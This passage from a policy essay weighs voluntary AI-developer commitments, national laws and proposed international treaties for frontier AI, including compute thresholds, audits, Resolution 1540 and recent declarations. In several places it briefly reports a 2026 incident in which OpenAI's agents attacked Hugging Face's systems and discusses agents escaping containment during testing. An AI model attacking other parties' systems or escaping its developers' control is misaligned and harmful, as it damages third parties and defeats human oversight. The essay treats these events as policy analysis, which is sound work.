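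Outsiders also have to take much of the progress on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's claim to have fixed those affecting its main safeguards. Their agreement with OpenAI about the July attack had excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned repairs. METR now wants independent investigations of the underlying causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that these would require access to the models and complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. A company can refuse all of this if no law requires it.

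Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and wants a judge to stop it from developing new models without safety limits that an outside party has approved. OpenAI points out to its critics that it slowed some of its work and held back a model that did not meet its own safety requirements, according to Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026). That is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether the model met them.

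The companies that have disclosed incidents had searched for them. A developer that reports nothing may have contained its agents well, or it may never have checked. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic corrected every fault they found, a less careful developer could still publish a dangerous model or let its agents loose on other people's computers.

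## Why the rules might have to be binding and international

Anyone who wants binding international rules has to show that neither national laws nor voluntary commitments would be enough. If national laws worked, each country could regulate its own developers, as the United States could deal with a careless American developer by passing a law. Even if national laws fell short, companies and governments could coordinate across borders without a treaty, as long as they kept their promises.

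### The least strict country

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a resident who builds higher than the neighbours gains nothing. Economists call this weakest-link protection, and supporters of international rules think safety from frontier AI works the same way.

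Supporters of international rules are mostly right about malicious actors. Suppose that companies in ten countries offer models that could help someone start an epidemic, and that nine of the countries require their companies to refuse such help. A malicious actor can still use a model from the tenth country over the internet, so the nine laws barely reduce the risk. Something similar happened in Anthropic's chikungunya case, where the scientists could use a competitor's more permissive model instead.

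Accidents by reckless developers are different, because each developer adds its own risk to the total. In the earlier example of ten companies that each have a 1 per cent risk a year, strict laws that cut nine companies' risk to 0.1 per cent each would lower the total from 9.6 to 1.9 per cent, even if the tenth changed nothing. National laws can therefore prevent many accidents without universal agreement, but they prevent fewer if companies move to escape them. If three of the nine moved to a lenient country and their risk returned to 1 per cent each, the total would rise to 4.5 per cent.

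A government also has less reason to be strict if foreigners suffer most of the harm. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so an American government that counted only American deaths would ignore 96 per cent of the deaths in a pandemic that affected all countries equally. It would still have a strong reason to act, since if such a pandemic killed ten million people, about 400,000 of them would be Americans. It would have much less reason to prevent smaller harms abroad, such as the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. Australia can punish hacking under its own law, but it has no right to send inspectors into an AI laboratory in California.

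Poorer countries have even less influence. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) points out that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models without producing any, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risks. That gives them good reason to want a say in the rules, but it doesn't show that they would all have to join before the rules could work.

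### Whether two countries would be enough

The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the risk followed computing capacity, an American law would cover three quarters of it, and a deal with China would raise that to nine tenths. Capacity is only a rough guide to risk, since a careless company with few chips may be more dangerous than a careful one with many. But most of the danger comes from a few laboratories in two countries, so it is hard to see why a treaty would need all 193 UN member states to sign.

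American law alone would leave a large gap, however, because Chinese companies also publish capable open-weight models, such as the one Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. If a Chinese company published a model that substantially helped malicious actors cause harm, Americans would be exposed to it whatever laws Congress had passed. People in China would be similarly exposed to a dangerous American model.

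A deal between the two governments would close most of that gap. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, calls for a binding accord that would require containment of self-improving models, outside safety audits before release, and joint early warning of AI-driven cyber and biological threats. Such an accord would be a binding international rule, so the two-country view is an objection to a worldwide treaty, but not to binding international rules unless two separate national laws would work as well. They might, if each government was confident that the other would pass and enforce its law.

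The US and Chinese governments may not agree on even this much. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee, a law professor at Seoul National University, writes that emergency safeguards such as the hotline the two governments agreed to set up in September may be the minimum common ground available.

A two-country deal might also stop working after some years. As chips and training methods improve, a level of ability that only two countries can reach today will probably become cheaper to reach. If the cost halved every year, a model that takes $1 billion to train now would take about $31 million in five years, which many more countries and companies could afford. The deal could still cover the most advanced models for as long as those two countries led, but it would not cover models built elsewhere that had become as dangerous as today's most advanced ones.

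Other countries could instead use access to their markets to influence AI companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU's members and others let companies sell to their combined markets only if they meet safety requirements, such as testing before deployment and independent audits. A company that wanted to keep those customers might then apply the stricter standard everywhere. But market access gives the importing countries little control over models that a company never sells, and the Hugging Face attack began with an internal prototype.

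In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall call for an international AI agency because they think the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a small number of powerful states. Their argument is about who should decide, so it would hold even if a two-country deal made everyone safer.

### Why a developer might break its promise

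Suppose two developers each choose between working carefully and working fast. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, with higher numbers being better. The other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Company is fast | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by working fast, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore work fast and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses it to describe the AI companies' position. A promise to be careful does not change the payoffs, but a law that took two points from any company that worked fast would make being careful the better choice, whatever the rival did.

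But a developer that fears a catastrophe or a public backlash may gain little from being the only fast company. If the 4 in the table were 2.5, each company would prefer to be careful as long as it expected its rival to be careful too. Reliable evidence about the rival would then matter more than the threat of a fine, and voluntary commitments with good inspections could be enough.

The pauses after the July attack give some support to this more hopeful version, because OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some training though no law required it. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, and a company that could keep its lead through a two-week pause might well lose it if it stopped for a year.

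Competition can also raise safety standards. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice persuaded them, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few conversations like this. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but objects that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to produce it, which pushes other companies to build more powerful systems faster.

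### Anthropic's changed pledge

The clearest example of a voluntary commitment under pressure is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company will manage catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge.

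In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a significant lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when it would have the most to lose by pausing. It does promise to keep its existing protections against AI help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do.

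Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the total risk depends on every developer. It writes in its policy that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

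This is strong evidence that a voluntary pledge can be dropped before anyone has to honour it. The pledge lasted 29 months at a company that presents itself as unusually careful. The evidence for a race between companies is weaker, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a strong reason to blame its rivals.

Some of the company's other reasons would also be problems for a law. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so the thresholds did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also cited a RAND report's judgement that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A law could make a company try harder, but it could not make the test results conclusive. If it required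 protection that nobody can yet provide, it would in effect ban the model.

The new policy fits the hopeful version of the race quite well, since Anthropic says it will be careful if it can be confident that the others are. That condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and were 90 per cent sure, independently, that each would be careful, it would be only 59 per cent sure that all five would be. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no benchmark, so their promises are hard to compare. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

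Voluntary policies have still had some effect. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the principles behind these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. The policies also gave lawmakers some practical experience to draw on.

### What the developers asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included company heads and chief scientists. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building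 its successors. A week later, more than 1,300 people had signed, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026). In it, Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory rules.

The letter itself is more cautious, asking for the means to slow down rather than for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The employees argue that no company or country can slow AI development alone. OpenAI endorsed the effort but said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

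Amodei went further in September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, mainly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
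- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei warned that some useful agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. He probably had competition law in mind, which restricts deals between rivals to hold back a product. If so, companies may need a change in the law before they can make some of the voluntary promises meant to replace legislation.

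In November, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests requirements for risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. His essays are therefore better evidence that an insider has lost faith in purely voluntary restraint than that he thinks a treaty must come first.

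### The suspicion that the leaders gain

Amodei has a commercial interest in his plan, because if every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. He argues that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This helps to explain why a leading company might accept the plan and why its competitors might not.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

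Regulation can also favour large companies because they can more easily afford to comply. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and half from one that earns $100 million. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. This would reduce large companies' advantage, but it would also exempt any small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

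These suspicions make the developers' testimony less reliable, but the danger could still be real. They count most against rules that the leading companies write, interpret or enforce. People who distrust Anthropic have at least as much reason to want an independent regulator as people who trust the company.

### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

States already have a general duty that could apply to frontier AI. In the 1930s the United States complained that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia were damaging crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that Canada was responsible, because no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another. The International Court of Justice has since recognised a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to other states' environments, and reaffirmed it in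 its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

The duty requires due diligence, which is the effort that can reasonably be expected of a government given what it knows, what it can do and how serious the harm could be. A government has not breached the duty if it regulates well and harm happens anyway. It may have breached it if it ignored a known danger, even if a private company caused the harm.

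In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out how states should prevent hazardous activities from harming other countries. Under its draft articles, states should require prior authorisation for these activities, assess their risks, notify the countries they may affect and consult them on prevention. The articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. That scope would suit frontier AI, where the probability of catastrophe is in dispute and the possible damage is enormous. But states have never turned the articles into a treaty.

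The articles also cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. They would cover a laboratory accident that spread a disease across a border, but probably not data theft. An epidemic started by a malicious actor with an AI's help is harder to classify, because the deaths would also depend on a criminal's decision to misuse what the developer built. A lawyer could argue that the developer's government should have foreseen the misuse, but would have to extend cases about smoke and polluted rivers well beyond their facts.

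Human rights law may offer a more direct argument. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that states must protect the right to life as well as respect it, so they must reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear. She wants governments to start negotiating treaties now, and she wants clearer liability rules because it is uncertain whether the company, the state or both would pay if an AI model killed people in another country.

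This body of law supports regulation, but not necessarily a new treaty. The United States could meet much of its duty with a good national statute. A treaty would mainly specify which tests and safeguards count as due diligence, so that a government could no longer claim that a few vague guidelines were enough. Enforcement is weak for now, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and another state could usually sue them there only with their consent.

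### Resolution 1540 as a precedent

The UN Security Council has already imposed binding rules on every state because of what small actors might do. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, a few months after investigators exposed the network the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had used to sell nuclear technology. Existing treaties mainly restrained states, and some states had not joined them, so the Council wanted to stop terrorists and traffickers from exploiting the gaps.

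The resolution's main requirements apply to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them:

- States must not support non-state actors who try to obtain or use these weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, and that also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
- They must keep account of related materials, guard them, and control their borders and exports.

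Each state decides how to do this, since the resolution asks for "appropriate effective" laws and supplies no model statute. The resolution also created a committee of Council members to review the results and gave states six months to report. In April 2006, about 18 months after the deadline, 62 of the UN's 191 members had not reported. More than 180 have now sent at least one report, and in 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate for another ten years.

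Counting the reports governments submit is easier than measuring what the resolution achieved. A government can list a law that its police never enforce. The committee has no power to punish governments, so it relies on their cooperation. Some governments also lacked the lawyers, customs officers or laboratories to carry out the resolution, so the committee matches them with states that offer help. More than a decade after the resolution, the Islamic State made and used mustard gas in parts of Syria and Iraq where neither government could enforce its laws. Nobody knows how many other plots the new controls prevented.

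The precedent shows that binding every state is possible and can lead to new laws, but enforcement still depends on the least capable government. This would matter less for rules on training frontier models than for rules on how people use them, because training takes place in a few wealthy countries.

Resolution 1540 was also much easier to accept than rules on frontier AI would be. No permanent member of the Security Council wanted private citizens to have nuclear weapons, and the resolution did not restrict the members' own arsenals. Rules on frontier AI would restrict legal products from companies that the US and Chinese governments consider vital to their economies and armies. Even Resolution 1540 drew objections in 2004 from some governments, including India's, that the Council's fifteen members should not make laws for all other states.

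Part of the resolution might already apply to AI, because its definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce these weapons. If a government became convinced that a model gave terrorists substantial help, it could put the model's weights on such a list and would then have a duty to control their export. This would address malicious actors but do almost nothing about a reckless developer whose agents escape during a test, because the resolution concerns weapons and the people who seek them.

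### What lawyers could do without a treaty

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and the lawyer Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that their profession should respond to the companies' warnings with urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

Koh has tried one way of making progress while governments disagree. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which published statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections. More than 100 leading figures in the field signed each statement. Official talks on such norms were "all stalemated", Koh explained in Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. The group also plans to address AI.

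A similar statement could define what due diligence requires of a government that hosts a frontier developer, perhaps including independent tests, secure storage of weights and prompt warnings to foreign victims. It would not bind anyone, but a court or a foreign ministry could cite it, and governments that followed it would gradually create the practice needed for customary international law. This could take many years, and a government that rejected the statement would probably also reject the customary rule.

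### How far the step holds

The case against relying on voluntary commitments is stronger than the case for international rules. Promises have produced real safeguards and short pauses, but Anthropic's changed pledge shows why nobody should expect a company to keep one through a long and expensive conflict with its interests. Good national laws would solve much of that problem, and they would prevent many accidents even if some countries refused to pass them.

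National laws are weakest against misuse of powerful open-weight models, because a model released in one country can put people everywhere at risk. Preventing this would take commitments from every state whose companies can build such a model, which for now mainly means the United States and China. The evidence supports a binding agreement between those two more strongly than a treaty that takes effect only once every country has joined, provided that other states can join the agreement before their own companies can build such models.

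## Proposed treaties and what governments have agreed so far

If the United States and China negotiated a binding agreement that other states could join later, they would have to settle which models it covers, what governments must do about those models, who can order a developer to stop, and how the agreement ends. Researchers have been drafting answers since 2023. Governments have signed several texts on frontier AI, but these contain hardly any legal obligations.

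### Four designs

Two of the main designs use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. More computation usually produces a more capable model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, so inspectors can measure computation more easily than they can measure danger.

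| Design | What triggers it | What states must do | Who decides | Danger it would reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Training above a compute threshold | Require audits; halt development if the risk is unacceptable | An international network of AI safety institutes | Both |
| Agreement against premature superintelligence | Training above 10^22 FLOP, large groups of chips, some research | Monitor medium-sized training runs, forbid larger ones, track chips | A council led by the United States and China | Mostly reckless development |
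| Framework convention | General duties from the start, detailed limits in later protocols | Cooperate and negotiate the limits | The member states together | Depends on the protocols |
| Market access on conditions | A company wants to sell a model in the member countries | Keep out models that have not passed tests and audits | The importing countries | Mostly misuse of commercial models |

### A halt if the audits go badly

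*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and proposes a conditional treaty. For models above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

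This treaty's rules would apply to a reckless developer before it released a model. The internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face would have needed an audit if its training had crossed the threshold. The treaty would also make it harder for malicious actors to steal a model's weights, and a pause could keep them from getting a dangerous model at all. The treaty would do little about models trained below the threshold or weights that are already public.

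Researchers disagree about where the compute threshold should be. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only above 10^26. A low threshold catches more of the dangerous models, but it also burdens many developers whose models are harmless.

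The computation threshold would also have to change over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Under one proposal, member states would meet at least once a year to review it, and some researchers think it may need revision every couple of months. States rarely amend treaties that fast, so they would have to let a technical body change the threshold.

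The treaty's biggest difficulty is that "unacceptable risk" depends on tests that are often inconclusive. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model can do well on a knowledge test without being dangerous, so the researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests tests that would convince anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came fairly close to this, but its results arrived too late to guide the release of the models it tested.

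When tests are inconclusive, whether developers can go ahead with a model depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose auditors examine 100 models and find 20 clearly safe, 5 clearly dangerous and 75 uncertain. Developers can go ahead with 95 of them if the institutes must prove danger, but only 20 if developers must prove safety, as some other treaty proposals would require. This choice could matter more than the exact threshold, so negotiators would probably fight harder over it.

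### A ban on the largest training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

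Their agreement would divide training runs into three groups:

- Developers could train models with up to 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP they would need approval, and officials would monitor the training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, states would forbid training altogether.

The upper limit on training is low. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that amount to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about five times that amount for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Both models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 go well beyond them. People could keep using safe existing AI applications, but nobody could train a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

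States would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, since developers could otherwise improve their models with better algorithms instead of more chips. States would have to find existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and many companies that have never trained a frontier model own more computing power than that.

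An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but other powerful states could join later, and as many countries as possible would join the agreement itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a deal between the two countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to bring in everyone else, by offering benefits where possible and by imposing sanctions or directly disrupting forbidden projects where necessary.

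If it worked, the agreement would prevent the most serious mistakes a reckless developer could make. It would also stop malicious actors from getting more capable models than those that exist now, but it could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The agreement is so strict because Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this is unacceptable. Someone who mainly fears an engineered epidemic has less reason to accept so broad a ban, since checks on release and access might remove much of that danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and they describe stages by which governments could approach it.

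### A convention first, limits later

A framework convention lets states begin before they agree on limits. According to Garekar, Balakrishnan asked the General Assembly to explore "all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also suggested an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields.

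The International Telecommunication Union mainly coordinates and sets technical standards, so a similar body for AI could publish a common test for dangerous abilities that companies would be free to ignore. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, so a convention modelled on it would be much stronger, but also much harder for the United States and China to accept.

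Earlier conventions have had very different results. States adopted a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 with hardly any specific limits, then added binding limits on harmful chemicals in the Montreal Protocol two years later. They adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified Kyoto, and China had no emission limits under it. If a protocol on frontier AI followed the same pattern as Kyoto, it would not limit development in the United States or China, where developers train most frontier models.

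Some researchers would include more in the convention itself. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors propose that only a joint international laboratory may develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. A single laboratory would end the race between reckless developers above the tolerable level and remove the unilateralist's curse. But everyone would then depend on the laboratory's judgement. The levels are also not numbers, so states would have to agree on who decides when a project has crossed one.

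### Rules for anyone who wants to sell

LaForge and Orr's plan for market access is the only one of the four designs that could start without American or Chinese consent. The importing countries would act under their own laws, but would need an agreement among themselves to set a common test. They could also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, according to PYMNTS. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a safety agenda and clear red lines for frontier AI in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

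The plan is stronger the more the members buy. Refusing their conditions would be very expensive for a company that earned 30 per cent of its revenue from them, but a company that earned only 3 per cent might leave their markets, and their citizens would lose access to its model. The plan also puts little pressure on developers that give their weights away, because they have no sales to lose.

Besides testing the product, importing countries could make sales conditional on audits of how a company contains its models during training. The audits would give those countries some influence over reckless development inside the laboratory. A company would probably resist opening its research to a dozen foreign governments, but it might accept one auditor they all trust.

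### How an agreement could end

A government is unlikely to accept a limit on AI development without knowing how it could get out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how one state can leave. This works less well for AI, because under most proposals the limits would end once developers can work safely.

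Finke discusses several ways out:

- **No exit clause.** Under general treaty law, a state can then usually leave only if all the others consent. This makes a hasty exit harder, but states may refuse to sign such a treaty.
- **A fixed period.** The treaty expires unless its members vote to extend it. Everyone can tell when the period ends, but developers who expect no extension can spend it preparing for a race.
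- **Expert judgement.** The limits loosen when a council of experts finds that safety research has made enough progress. This comes closest to the treaty's purpose, but governments may not want experts to make the decision for them.
- **Extraordinary events.** One state may leave if it explains what has changed. North Korea announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in this way, and the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

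Finke recommends a combination in which states would accept limits for a fixed period and create an organisation at the start to specify the conditions for safe development before the period ends. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. The drawback is that governments would sign without knowing those conditions, so they would argue fiercely about who runs the organisation.

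Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. He considers a case where a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members who had to wait longer might fall behind before they were free to respond. But short notice also helps a member that wants to leave for its own advantage, because the others have only four months to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. Negotiators cannot fully protect members against both dangers without reliable early warning of new data centres.

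### One treaty that binds

The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as developing at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and UN processes for all countries. Few of the results are legally binding.

The main exception is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention, which takes effect after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It binds only the states that ratify it. The United States signed it under President Biden, but signing alone does not oblige a country to carry out a treaty. China took no part in the negotiations.

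The convention was not designed for the dangers discussed here. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that this exception covers an escape like the one at OpenAI, but the convention sets no compute threshold, requires no outside audits and provides no power to stop a training run.

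### Calls and declarations

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* proposes a cautious step towards a treaty. Its signatories want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", according to the text that the President of Finland published. The institution should be able to set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The text commits nobody to creating the institution and leaves the thresholds undefined.

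Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. PYMNTS reported that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency by 30 October. This call was probably the same text, and if so, it had gained at least nine signatories in under six weeks.

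At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted it to be "principles-based", which could describe a declaration as easily as a treaty. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he hoped countries would compare their safety assessments and share lessons from serious incidents without all having to adopt the same approach.

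The Paris declaration of 9 November is more specific. Its signatories agreed to work on a common way of evaluating models, clearer responsibilities and an early warning system for serious incidents. Companies would let outsiders do some of the testing, according to BetaKit. They would also contribute to a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make different companies' models easier to compare, according to Global News. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the tests should cover both malicious use and loss of control, so the declaration addresses malicious actors and reckless developers. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law expert at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content but that it would never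 work without regulators to follow up.

Counts of the signatories vary, probably because the list is still open. A Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names leaders of six countries and ten companies, including Hugging Face and the French company Mistral AI. Global News adds Japan, which A Haber omits. Japan's prime minister did comment on the meeting, stressing that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

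### What Washington has signed

The American government has preferred agreements that place no international limits on its companies. In September President Trump and several technology executives signed an accord at the White House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, and that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Google and Meta joined this accord but not the Paris declaration. No other government is a party to it, so it gives foreigners no say over American developers.

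The San Francisco Declaration is an international agreement mostly about protecting the AI industry. The United States signed it on 15 November with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry needs, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's official name for all AI, including today's.) They also plan five working groups. Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains* lists one on security and resilience and another on policies that favour innovation.

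Better protection against theft would make it harder for malicious actors to obtain a closed model, but the declaration does not limit what developers in signatory countries may train or release. China did not sign, and its foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the following week.

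### Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. This agreement matters most for a future treaty, but it is also the vaguest. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, explained that neither government would have a clear way to show it had not ordered an attack if AI agents from its country broke into the other's sensitive systems. A quick call could prevent a reckless developer's accident from becoming an international crisis.

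VOA reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that senior officials relied on direct contact. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked who would answer at each end and whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. A government that can decide for itself what counts can stay silent about anything embarrassing.

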